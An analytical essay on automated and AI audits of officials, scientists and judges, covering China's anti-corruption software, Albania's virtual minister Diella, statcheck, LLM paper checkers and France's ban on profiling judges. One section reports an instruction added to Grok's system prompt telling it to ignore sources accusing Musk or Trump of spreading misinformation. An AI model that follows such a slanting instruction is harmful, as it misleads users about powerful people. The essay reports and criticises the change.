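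That is about 24,000 yuan (roughly $3,300) per lead, so a typical case is probably small. In one case from the city of Ningbo, a village official claimed more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefits while drawing a public allowance for his post. Each payment looked fine to the department that made it, and the software found the conflict by comparing the two sets of records.

A precision of 73% would be impressive for an audit on this scale, but the same organisation runs the system, confirms its alerts and publishes the result. Elsewhere in China, about 30% of Zhejiang's alerts became leads. In Jingmen, a city in Hubei province, 43 models flagged over 3,900 suspicious entries and produced 85 leads, or about 2%, according to an article that Cowhig (2026) translated in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*. The two systems may define alerts and leads differently, so their rates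 are only loosely comparable.

The number of corruption reports does not show whether corruption is falling. Ortner and Chassang prove that changing how a government pays its inspectors can raise the number of reports while misconduct either rises or falls, because the number also depends on how many cases inspectors suppress.

The central government is extending the approach to public contracts. In early 2026, eight national agencies issued guidelines for using AI to look for bid-rigging and supervise the committees that review bids, according to a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The month before, state television had covered the case of Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in Zhejiang. The software flagged suspicious scores in old tenders, and investigators found that he had taken bribes from bidders to pay off reviewers. A court sentenced him to two and a half years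 in prison.

### Who is watched and who is exempt

A county government could drop Zero Trust, but a village official in Zhejiang has no say over a provincial system backed by the central commission. The two cases suggest that automated audits in China survive when higher authorities use them to watch lower ones. Zhejiang's system may also have survived because the province is richer than the places that tried Zero Trust, or because the technology had improved by the time the system started.

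Most of the people in the published cases are also junior. Besides the village official and Feng, the article that Cowhig translated describes a village finance administrator, the deputy director of a nursing home and a former deputy bureau director. This does not prove that the software is not used on their superiors, because junior officials far outnumber senior ones and the party may prefer not to publicise how it catches senior ones. But the published figures don't show that anyone uses the system to check the people who control it.

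Senior officials in China do lose their jobs over corruption. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites 56 high-ranking officials placed under investigation in 2024. It doesn't link any of those investigations to an AI alert, and it notes that some of the best-known officials also faced charges of political disloyalty. Investigations of senior officials seem to depend more on the leadership's decisions than on an AI system's score.

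A ruler can use an accurate audit unfairly by acting only on its findings against rivals. Suppose a ruler has 100 rivals and 100 allies in office, and the software flags 20 people in each group, correctly in 15 cases and wrongly in 5. The ruler investigates all 20 flagged rivals, punishes the 15 guilty ones and drops every flag against an ally. The software's published precision is 75%, and an outsider who examined only the punishments would find nothing wrong, because everyone punished was guilty.

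An independent body could find the evidence in the 20 dropped flags by rechecking a random sample of dismissed cases, as the engineering colleges rechecked readings in Gujarat. The body would also need to know whose records the system contains, because if the ruler had kept the allies' records out of the database, there would be no flags against them to sample.

### One sentence in Grok's instructions

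Changing an AI system's written instructions can be even simpler than choosing among its flags. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded. People use it to check claims about public figures, including Musk, though it is not strictly an audit system. Like other chatbots, it receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation.

In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, saying the employee had made the change without asking anyone. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had removed the instruction as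 soon as people pointed it out.

This account comes only from xAI, which had an obvious interest in blaming one employee. But even if it is true, one person could apparently change what Grok told all its users about the company's owner without anyone else's approval. Doing the same at a newspaper would be harder, because it would require winning over many reporters and editors, some of whom would probably object or make it public.

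Users caught the change because xAI let them read the prompt. Babuschkin argued that this showed the system working as it should, and he had a point, since a company with a secret prompt could have kept such a line for much longer. But a developer can also shape a chatbot's answers through training, which users can't detect by reading the prompt. Users also have to trust that the prompt they can read is the one in use. An audit agency that relied on a commercial model would need to regularly test the model's answers about powerful people, including the model's owner.

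The line did not make Grok reliably loyal, either. When Nolan's magazine, Fortune, asked about Musk that month, Grok said that he amplified disinformation.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in presenting an AI system as a way to protect public money. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, a virtual assistant with a human face, as minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and rid them of corruption.

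More than a year later, there is little sign of that. In October 2026 a human minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was still only promising to bring AI into public procurement. She expected it to begin "within autumn", Abc News reported in *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as autumn of the following year, so the starting date is unclear. In November the government presented a new system in which a central body will buy on behalf of ministries, with help from the United Nations' procurement office. AI is to support every stage, but the agency's notice *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* states that humans will still make the decisions.

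Diella has kept the title of minister and introduced the new centralized procurement system in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama also announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella (24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

Keeping people responsible for tenders is sensible, but it means that the honesty of the people around Diella matters much more than its own. 24 ore's *OCCRP*, which relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that the agency that created Diella was itself under investigation for rigging tenders and working with a criminal group. An investigation doesn't prove guilt, but if the suspicions are correct, people who rigged tenders controlled the auditor from the start.

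The journalist Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the project a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation alone cannot support a judgement that harsh. It is easier to defend the milder criticism that Diella has brought the government a great deal of publicity as an opponent of corruption, while people still make the decisions it was supposed to take over. Zhejiang's figures may be flattering, but outsiders can at least question them.

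### A new check on American housing grants

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sends out about $77 billion a year, much of it to local governments and housing organisations. Its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told a Senate committee in July 2026 that the department did not know how the recipients spent the money. He planned to use AI to collect the invoice or contract behind every payment a grant recipient makes to a supplier. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending* (2026) reported in September that HUD had tested the tool on ten recipients and aimed to launch it on 30 September. Dennis called the test a "great success".

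It is reasonable for a department to want to know where $77 billion goes. But housing and technology experts told FedScoop that the tool could enable politically motivated decisions, and that small organisations might lack the money to contest its mistakes. A week before the planned launch, none of the dozens of housing groups and think tanks FedScoop contacted had heard of the tool. It was also missing from HUD's public list of its AI systems, which a source at the department said was being updated.

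Nobody has shown that HUD has used the tool against political opponents, but the volume of data makes these fears reasonable. Suppose 1% of payments have an innocent paperwork fault, such as a missing date. An organisation that makes 500 payments would then have a 99% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The software could correctly flag almost every large recipient, and officials would have to decide which flags to pursue. Even if they pursued only recipients in cities run by the other party, each case would be based on a real error.

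A grant recipient would struggle to prove this from its own file, which would show a genuine fault and a legitimate question about it. It would need to compare its case with similar faults that HUD let pass elsewhere, and only HUD would have the records of those. Congress or the department's inspector general could obtain those records and compare how often HUD pursued the same fault in different places.

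## Discrediting the findings

People who have no control over an auditor can still argue that its findings are wrong. They are often partly right, because a tool that looks for rare misconduct can be wrong about most of the claims it flags even if it seldom misjudges an honest one.

Suppose a tool checks 10,000 expense claims, of which 100 are irregular. It catches 90% of the irregular claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Of its 585 flags, 90 are correct and 495 are wrong, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is about 15%. A critic can truthfully say that about 85% of the tool's flags are wrong, even though the developer is also right that it clears 95% of honest claims.

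Catching all 100 irregular claims would raise the tool's precision only to 17%. Cutting the wrong flags from 5% to 0.5% of honest claims would leave about 50 wrong flags and raise precision to about 65%. A human reviewer could also remove most of the wrong flags, but checking 585 flags at ten minutes each would take almost 100 hours.

Publishing raw flags with names attached is therefore risky. At the 5% rate, a legislator who files 40 honest claims a month can expect two of them to be falsely flagged. Critics can discredit the audit by publicising only its most embarrassing mistake, since readers cannot tell which of the other flags are sound. These errors also give honest legislators a reason to side with the dishonest ones against the audit.

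### Rosie's public posts

The volunteers behind Rosie, the Brazilian expenses checker, took this risk. In *Scientists Are Using Twitter to Battle Brazil’s Congressional Corruption*, an opinion piece in Vice, they reported that Rosie had flagged 11,388 expenses and put 816 politicians under suspicion. Some claims were hard to explain innocently, such as 13 meals in one day, or 30 pounds of food at a single meal in a restaurant that charges by weight. One politician had bought goods in the south of Brazil while voting in Brasília, hours away.

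But the piece described the flagged expenses as "either outliers or clearly illegal", and an outlier is just an unusual claim, not necessarily an illegal one. The Twitter account asked its followers to point out false positives, but only after it had named the politician. Nobody seems to have published a figure for Rosie's precision.

The volunteers had meant to be more careful, and named politicians only after the official route failed. The founder who created the Twitter account was in Italy at the time, and told Odilla and Veloso that being abroad reduced the number of bad things that could happen. Other volunteers criticised him, but the argument soon ended because politicians began to respond and some returned money.

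The project's best-known success is a member of Congress who repaid BRL 727 for the 13 meals. The Brazilian news site G1 reported the repayment in 2016, before the Twitter account existed, so the public posts cannot have caused it. *Operation Love Serenade*, a Harvard student essay from about 2018, puts the number of repayments in the dozens, out of thousands of flags. The share of flags that led to repayment is a poor guide to how many were correct, since a guilty member could ignore the flag and an innocent one might pay a small sum to end the matter.

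Most members ignored Rosie. They had little need to dispute its accuracy while no official body was acting on its flags, and the public gradually lost interest. Twitter's rules on automated accounts also stopped Rosie from tagging politicians, which its creators say reduced engagement. Rosie last posted in November 2022. Some of the project's founders had feared much worse. They kept their passports at hand and memorised escape routes, and one thought he had been followed.

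A second Brazilian group, Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), relies more on people. Its software flags suspicious expenses, and volunteers then examine receipts and request further information. In its first campaign, they also visited suppliers' addresses to check that the companies were real. OPS calculates that politicians have repaid over BRL 6.22 million because of its work. Human checking may not explain this result, because OPS pursued large bills for fuel and car hire, while Rosie's project put the typical misused sum at about $7. Despite these checks, politicians still attacked the group's founder. One accused him of working for an opponent, and others filed formal complaints that took up much of his time.

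### A president against the satellites

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) had much better evidence than Rosie when the president attacked it. It monitors the Amazon with two systems. DETER scans satellite images daily and alerts inspectors to new clearing so they can reach the site quickly. PRODES uses sharper images to calculate how much forest the Amazon loses each year from August to July. DETER is faster but less reliable for any one month, because clouds can hide a clearing for weeks and an alert in June may concern trees felled in April.

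By July 2019 the alerts were rising steeply. President Jair Bolsonaro told foreign journalists that the figures were false and suggested that INPE's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, might be working for a non-governmental organisation. He also complained that such figures damaged Brazil's image, and wanted the government to see them before publication. Galvão publicly defended the data and called the president's behaviour cowardly. The government dismissed him in early August and appointed an air force officer as interim director.

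The environment minister, Ricardo Salles, made the more specific criticism that some of the June alerts recorded older clearing. This was a fair point about a single month, but if old clearing explained the whole rise, the annual survey, PRODES, should have shown little increase. Its November estimate was a loss of 9,762 square kilometres for the year to July 2019, about 30% more than the year before, and INPE later revised this up to 10,129. DETER's faster alerts covered only about 6,800 over the same 12 months, so they had understated the clearing.

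INPE kept publishing data after Galvão was removed, and outsiders such as the Brazilian research institute Imazon could analyse satellite images themselves. But the government delayed the release of one awkward figure. INPE's report for the year to July 2021, which showed a forest loss of more than 13,000 square kilometres, was dated late October but was not published until mid-November, after that year's UN climate summit had ended.

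Galvão became better known than he had been as director, and the journal *Nature* included him in its list of ten people who mattered in science in 2019. In 2023, under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, he became head of the CNPq, Brazil's main federal council for research funding. INPE's measurements then helped the new government by showing that annual clearing had fallen below 6,000 square kilometres by 2025.

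### Fifty thousand reports on psychology papers

Psychologists usually report a statistical test as a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend largely on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a free program called statcheck can find results written in American Psychological Association style, recalculate each p-value and flag any mismatch.

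In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, ran the error-checking program statcheck on more than 50,000 papers and posted a report on each to PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* cites his earlier research, which found that about half of psychology papers contained at least one statistical error and about one in eight contained an error that affected the statistical conclusions.

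Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist in Germany, received STATCHECK reports on two of his papers. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), he checked every flag and found five real mistakes and 30 false alarms, a precision of 14%, slightly lower than in the expenses example. Most of the false alarms came from a correction that makes a test more cautious when the data violate one of its assumptions. Researchers usually report the corrected p-value with the original degrees of freedom, so the numbers don't match. STATCHECK would not have flagged a paper for wrongly leaving out the correction.

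Schmidt's papers used this correction heavily, so they were not typical, but his other complaints applied to everyone. He said that nobody had read the papers before posting the reports, and that authors could not tell whether a report was a friendly reminder or an accusation of misconduct, because PubPeer was known for exposing forged data. In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), the German Psychological Society asked that authors be able to check and answer the results before publication, and that false reports be removed immediately. It also asked that nobody use statcheck, even in scientific articles, until its error rates were clear.

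The developers preferred public reports because, according to *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016), writing to authors privately about errors had led to no documented corrections. In a separate letter, Hartgerink (2016) pointed out that authors got an email and could reply on PubPeer, and that one author of a flagged paper had called the report a "great service". He promised to rescan the papers with a better version of the tool and post corrections, but according to Schmidt, even demonstrably wrong comments were still uncorrected by May 2017.

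The dispute over accuracy was easier to settle because accuracy could be measured. The developers' study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), put overall accuracy at between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on settings and assumptions. Schmidt calculated from the same data that only 29 of 48 flags (60%) were correct. Both figures can be right. Schmidt estimated that only 5% of the tests were truly inconsistent, so a program that flagged nothing would have been 95% accurate.

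Statcheck's developers and Schmidt also disagreed about how many errors it misses. The developers reported that it caught at least 85%, while Schmidt put the figure at 52%. The gap probably comes from the 435 of 1,120 tests that the program did not recognise and so could not check. Missed errors matter a great deal to a journal that wants papers without errors, but hardly at all to an author whose paper has been flagged.

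Schmidt's objection improved understanding of the tool. The developers had originally estimated that corrections were very rare. The new study found that they were more common than that, but that they did not explain the high rate of errors in psychology. The profession's reporting was careless, though Schmidt cites a reanalysis by the psychologist Daniël Lakens that found most of the discrepancies to be small.

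### The same program in private

Journals adopted statcheck despite the dispute. PsychOpen, a psychology publisher, has run it on every accepted research article since the start of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. An author can then clear up a false alarm with a short explanation to an editor, whereas a false alarm on PubPeer could damage their reputation.

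*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compares two journals that adopted statcheck with two similar journals that did not, using more than 147,000 statistics from over 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals with statcheck. The journals chose whether to adopt it, so those that did may also have been improving for other reasons, such as stricter editors.

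The study counts only results that software could extract, and small changes in formatting can hide a result from statcheck. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested 187 short strings of text and found that an extra space, or a semicolon in place of a comma, was enough. An author could therefore conceal an error with one keystroke, but there is no evidence that anyone does, and correcting the number is usually just as easy.

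### What AI checkers have met with

Language models can check formulas, tables and arguments in addition to p-values. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, and a second tried to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%.

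The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, or about 11,650 in all. If its precision was the same throughout, nearly 2,000 of those flags were wrong. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrased their examples and did not name the papers, so the wrong flags embarrassed nobody. The results would also have been a poor way to single anyone out, because the checker flagged 99.2% of the papers and most of the mistakes were minor.

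Other tools have done much worse. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks manuscripts and their references. Another AI model rated 14% of a set of 379 of its findings true, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from searching for references by title, while simple checks of the text were almost always right. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three openly available models flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read. A manual check of some of the flagged errors found a mixture of false, trivial and plausible ones. Those models were weaker than the best available in 2026, but anyone can run them and post the output.

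Newer benchmarks often leave out the false positive rate, the figure an accused author would most want to know. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, but the test did not measure how often they flagged errors that weren't there.

In November 2026 a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped to find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) objected that many of these were the AI's errors. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few papers Torrey knew. The first item on the list concerned a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and found that the proposed correction relied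 too heavily on a calibration that his field generally avoids.

Durrett also showed that the scale of the audit was easy to misread. The project had "audited" about 50,000 papers, but most of them only for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers. These objections to the headline are serious, but Torrey checked only a handful of claims and chose papers he was familiar with, so his verdicts do not show what share of the 872 reported errors are wrong.

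The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had a much better experience on a smaller scale. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), he describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his research areas, including one of his own. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all were real. Mathematicians can often settle whether a proof contains a mistake, whereas astrophysicists may reasonably disagree about whether a simulation "matches" the data. Castillo-Ramirez also checked every flag before telling anyone about it.

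Some critics accept the finding but dispute the penalty. When the preprint site arXiv announced sanctions for papers with AI-invented citations, several researchers quoted in Futurism's *Check Your Work* called the sanctions too strict. One asked what should happen to an author who cannot verify a citation written in a language only a co-author reads. That is a good question about who deserves punishment, but the citation is still false.

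### Telling a sound objection from a self-serving one

Critics of these audits attacked the accuracy of the findings, the auditor's motive and the auditor as a person. An attack on accuracy can be checked against the records. Motive matters most when outsiders have to take the auditor's word, as they do with the secret alerts in Zhejiang, and much less when anyone can recalculate a p-value or download a satellite image. Satellite images would have shown the same deforestation even if Galvão had been working for an environmental group.

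Other objections are based on principle, so better accuracy would not answer them. Examples include French judges' complaints about software that profiles their rulings and the accusation of "spying" made against Truleo in Seattle.

A critic's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine an objection closely, but not to dismiss it. Schmidt was angry about being flagged twice, and he was right about the corrections. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a harder case, an article warning that sites like PubPeer can blur the line between feedback and attack. One author had 86 papers flagged on PubPeer, and the article cited a work that does not exist. The warning is still partly true, because someone did use PubPeer to make false accusations in a case covered by Retraction Watch's *Fabricated allegations of image manipulation baffle expert* (2026).

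It is more useful to ask whether the critic says which flags are wrong and why. Schmidt listed the flags he disputed, explained what caused them and admitted five real mistakes. Bolsonaro rejected the figures as a whole and identified no supposedly cleared forest that was still standing. Salles gave a reason, but it implied something about the annual survey that turned out to be false. A critic who repeats an objection after its implications have proved false is probably not worried about accuracy.

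Critics' motives also show in whether they object to errors in their favour. People who want to escape detection have no reason to complain about what a tool misses. Böschen's main complaint was that statcheck overlooks most results, and Schmidt warned colleagues who boasted of a clean report that they might have left out a correction they needed. Acting on either criticism would have made the tool catch more. By contrast, a politician who accepts an audit when it clears an ally but calls it partisan when it flags one is objecting to the result.

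A random sample would measure the precision of a disputed audit, which none of these tests does. The two sides could agree on a reviewer to check 100 randomly chosen flags and count how many were correct. If 83 were, the true share would very probably lie between about 75% and 90%, and if 15 were, it would be roughly 8% to 22%. The public would learn far more from either result than from a list of errors chosen by the auditor or false alarms chosen by the critic. At an hour per flag, checking 100 of the 872 astrophysics claims would take one expert about two and a half weeks.

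## Using the law against the audit

People who lose the argument over an audit's accuracy can still go to a court or a parliament. Some legal challenges make an auditor explain its scores and correct its mistakes, while others stop it from scoring anyone. X sued researchers over advertising revenue it lost after their reports. Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down much of the law behind automated checks on officials' wealth. In 2019 the French parliament made it a crime to analyse the record of a named judge.

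### A website that compared judges

Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning specialist, built the free website SupraLegem with Anthony Sypniewski in 2016. Its software labelled the rulings of France's administrative courts, which hear disputes between people and the state. The labels included the court, the topic and the winner, so users could compare how different judges had decided similar cases.

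Benesty also published an analysis of rulings on foreigners. *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, Verfassungsblog, 2019) reports that some judges rejected almost all applications and others rejected very few. Langford and Madsen found the evidence of bias compelling because the sample was large and the courts distributed cases at random. Without random distribution, a judge could have a high rejection rate because of receiving weaker cases.

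Panels make such figures harder to interpret, because French courts publish one decision per panel and do not show how each judge voted. Suppose a judge votes to reject half of all applications, but always sits with two colleagues who each vote to reject 90%. If the three vote independently and the majority decides, the panel rejects 90% of applications (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.81), and a website would list the moderate judge among the harshest. Rotating the colleagues largely solves this problem, but it also hides some real differences. A judge who votes to reject 90% of applications would show a rate of only 70% when sitting with two colleagues who each vote to reject half.

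Benesty had sent his analysis to the judiciary in advance and received no comment. Once judges learned about the website, many emailed him, and the administrative judges' union published several critical articles. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, written online under the name pommedeterresautee, he has since described SupraLegem as a side project for tax research and denied that it was meant to score judges. Tax research may well have been the original purpose, but he did publish comparisons of judges in immigration cases.

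### What the judges' unions wanted

A 2016 law required French courts to put their rulings online for free. The justice ministry asked a group led by the law professor Loïc Cadiet to work out how, and the group reported in *L'open data des décisions de justice* (Ministère de la Justice, 2017). Hiding the parties' names was relatively uncontroversial. Whether to hide the judges' names was a harder question, and much of the evidence on it concerned SupraLegem.

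*Annexes du rapport sur l'open data des décisions de justice* (2017) records that the administrative judges' union, the SJA, used the website SupraLegem as its first example at the hearings. The SJA said that the site had sorted judges into those "for" and "against" foreigners, and that people unfamiliar with the courts would read any such data that way. It feared that litigants would combine rulings with other information about a judge, such as "likes" on Facebook, and use the profile to demand a different judge. Such demands were rare at the time, but the SJA warned that if litigants repeatedly targeted the same judge, the president of the court might move that judge to another field.

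This is a serious objection, because litigants could then remove a judge from immigration cases without proving bias in any individual case. The SJA wanted the courts to hide judges' names, as did the USMA, another administrative judges' union, and the USM, the largest union of judges in the ordinary courts. According to Benesty, the USM was particularly worried that the media or court managers would compare judges and that the results might affect their careers.

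French judges also argued that publishing statistics by name would push them towards the average. That would be good if a judge was rejecting applications out of prejudice, but harmful if the judge correctly thought that colleagues were misreading the law.

The Syndicat de la magistrature, another judges' union, supported hiding more details in sensitive cases but opposed removing judges' names. Its representatives said that judges should not hide. Benesty sided with most of the unions. He told the Cadiet group that the names had no technical use and exposed judges to pressure, and that judges' positions should be known inside a court but not outside it.

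His claim about technical use is true of a tool that searches for legal arguments, but not of one that compares judges, which needs some way to tell them apart. Replacing each name with a code would be enough, although people who knew the court could probably still identify some of the judges.

Judges do not always resist publication. Marc van Opijnen, an adviser to the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, told the group that Dutch judges had themselves decided long ago to publish rulings because it helped the courts analyse their own case law. But the courts publish only some lower-court rulings, which makes it harder to calculate a judge's record.

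### Names without statistics

The Cadiet group recommended regulating the new tools through transparency, light public oversight and certification, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. Parliament instead restricted the use of judges' names. The Senate had wanted to prevent anyone from identifying judges in the published rulings, but the National Assembly kept the names in. *Amendement n° CL721*, an early attempt by Forteza and Belhamiti, would have barred any reuse of the names, but it lapsed. Legislators then adopted *Amendement n° 1425*, by Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018).

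That version became part of Article 33 of the justice reform law of March 2019. It forbids reusing the identity of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their "actual or supposed" professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, the same penalties as for collecting personal data unfairly. Terlier and colleagues wanted to stop people from claiming that one judge was harsher than another, or ruled more often for women than for men.

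The ban covers actual practices as well as supposed ones, so an accurate comparison is as illegal as a false one. A researcher could use random assignment, account for the make-up of each panel and publish every step, and still commit the offence. The words "or effect" mean that good intentions may not help either.

Most of the judges' unions had asked for the names to be left out of the data, although popular accounts often describe the ban as a victory for the judges. In its *Note de l'Union syndicale des magistrats au groupe de travail* (2025), USM recalls warning legislators in 2018 against leaving the names in. Legislators left them in and instead created a criminal penalty for using the data.

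Opponents of the bill asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, to strike down the ban. They argued that knowing more about how courts decide would make litigants more equal. According to McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*, the Council found that the ban did not infringe the right to a fair procedure or upset the balance between the parties. It accepted that judge-by-judge analysis could help litigants choose their court or judge, and so distort the working of justice. A French lawyer quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *France’s Controversial Judge Data Ban* says the Council was also concerned about pressure on judges.

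The worry that litigants will choose their judges is strongest where they can choose between courts, for example in two cities. Where a court assigns cases at random, a litigant can still use a judge's record to decide whether to settle or ask for a different judge. But a large law firm learns much about judges' records from experience that a person who goes to court once in a lifetime lacks. Banning public statistics may therefore widen the gap between them, which was the challengers' argument about equality.

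Langford and Madsen make a different objection, based on freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. They accept that a state may protect judges from destructive and unfounded attacks, but they consider a blanket ban with a five-year maximum sentence disproportionate, especially as it has no exception for research. Read literally, the ban covers their own statistical work and even traditional scholarship that links a legal doctrine to particular judges. They also ask whether it applies to studies of French judges on international courts.

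A prosecutor would probably struggle to convict a professor for criticising a judge's reasoning in one case, since the law's sponsors said they were targeting profiling and ranking. But a cautious university lawyer might not rely on that, and the law's wording puts a statistician at much greater risk. The Constitutional Council's decision does not settle the objection, because the Council tests laws against the French constitution and leaves the European Convention to other courts.

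### No known prosecutions

In 2025 the justice minister asked a group chaired by Daniel Ludet, a retired judge of France's highest civil and criminal court, to review the system. The group interviewed more than 60 people and found no prosecutions under the ban, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025). Legal publishers and technology companies had nevertheless refrained from profiling judges. One of them, Predictice, told Artificial Lawyer in 2019 that it would analyse courts instead and that the law would not affect its customers.

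Informal profiling continued, starting with simple internet searches. The group thought the ban could do little about people operating from abroad, so the law mainly stopped companies with a French address and a reputation to protect, and those companies are also the easiest to regulate. The law also deters researchers who might have published their methods for others to check.

Ludet's group also looked for the harm that the unions predicted. It found one proven case linked directly to the online rulings, in which fellow holidaymakers demanded that a judge explain decisions they had found there. Threats against judges usually came during the trial, before the ruling. The USM describes another judge whom a parent confronted at her son's school about an acquittal, but the parent knew her name from the press, so hiding it in the online database would not have helped.

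One case is weak evidence of danger, but the database did not yet contain the rulings most likely to provoke violence. Lower criminal courts were due to start publishing their rulings by the end of 2026. The USM was particularly worried about organised crime. It also pointed out that once search engines have copied a ruling, a judge who wins the right to have their name removed can hardly get it removed from the copies.

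The group proposed, almost unanimously, to hide the names of all judges, clerks and lawyers. Nine of its twelve members worked or had worked for the courts or the justice ministry, and the other three were law professors. They justified the proposal partly by arguing that judges' names no longer had economic value because the law forbade profiling. Companies could pay for fuller versions of the rulings under an agreement with the court, while the public would get the censored ones.

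A court staff union and the judges' union (UNSA-SJ and USM, 2025) had pressed the minister for the same change a month earlier. The government then put it into a criminal justice bill. Article 10 would also have removed the names from copies of rulings that courts give to third parties, according to an explanatory note from the Assemblée nationale. The Senate agreed to this for judges and clerks but not for lawyers.

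In June 2026 the National Assembly adopted amendments deleting Article 10. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, argued that open rulings serve the public interest. Another sponsor, Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, said that removing the names would make case law harder to analyse. He had also signed the 2018 amendment that made it a crime to analyse judges by name. His two positions are compatible if the names are meant to help readers understand a single ruling, but together they give the public records that nobody may legally combine to analyse a named judge's decisions.

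### Houston's secret scores

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had a much stronger complaint about an algorithm. Their school district bought scores from the software company SAS, whose EVAAS program estimated each teacher's effect on test results by comparing pupils' progress with the state average. The district could end a teacher's contract because of low scores. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores itself.

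The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. American courts give public bodies wide freedom to choose imperfect measures. But he allowed a claim to go to trial under procedural due process, the constitutional rule that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away something a person has a right to, such as a job under contract.

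A fair procedure includes telling employees enough about the case against them that they can show it is wrong. A score can be wrong because someone assigned a pupil to the wrong class or because the code has a bug, and a Houston teacher could not check for either. The union's expert had limited access to the system but could not reproduce the scores. Even a known error was hard to fix, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

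The judge did not require SAS to reveal its code. He suggested that the district could instead stop basing dismissals on scores that teachers could not check. The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while they remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. It had let its contract with SAS lapse the year before, so the lawsuit was not the only reason the system ended.

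Due process limits what a government may do to a person, so it would not have helped the French judges in the way it helped the Houston teachers. SupraLegem was a private website that could embarrass judges but had no power to dismiss them. If a court president had used its figures to decide promotions, the judges' position would have been much closer to the teachers'.

### Missouri and a chatbot's ranking

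In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* states that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Donald Trump last, despite policies such as moving the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

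Bailey relied on a state law against deceiving consumers. He argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so a deliberately slanted answer would be false advertising. He demanded that the companies explain how they treated political views and hand over internal records about how they selected or suppressed information. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that the demand for records could cover almost every document about training their models.

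The theory can make sense in some cases. If a company promised neutrality but secretly told its chatbot to protect a politician, customers could reasonably feel cheated. Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation would have been a better place to start, but Bailey had not written to xAI at the time of Platformer's column.

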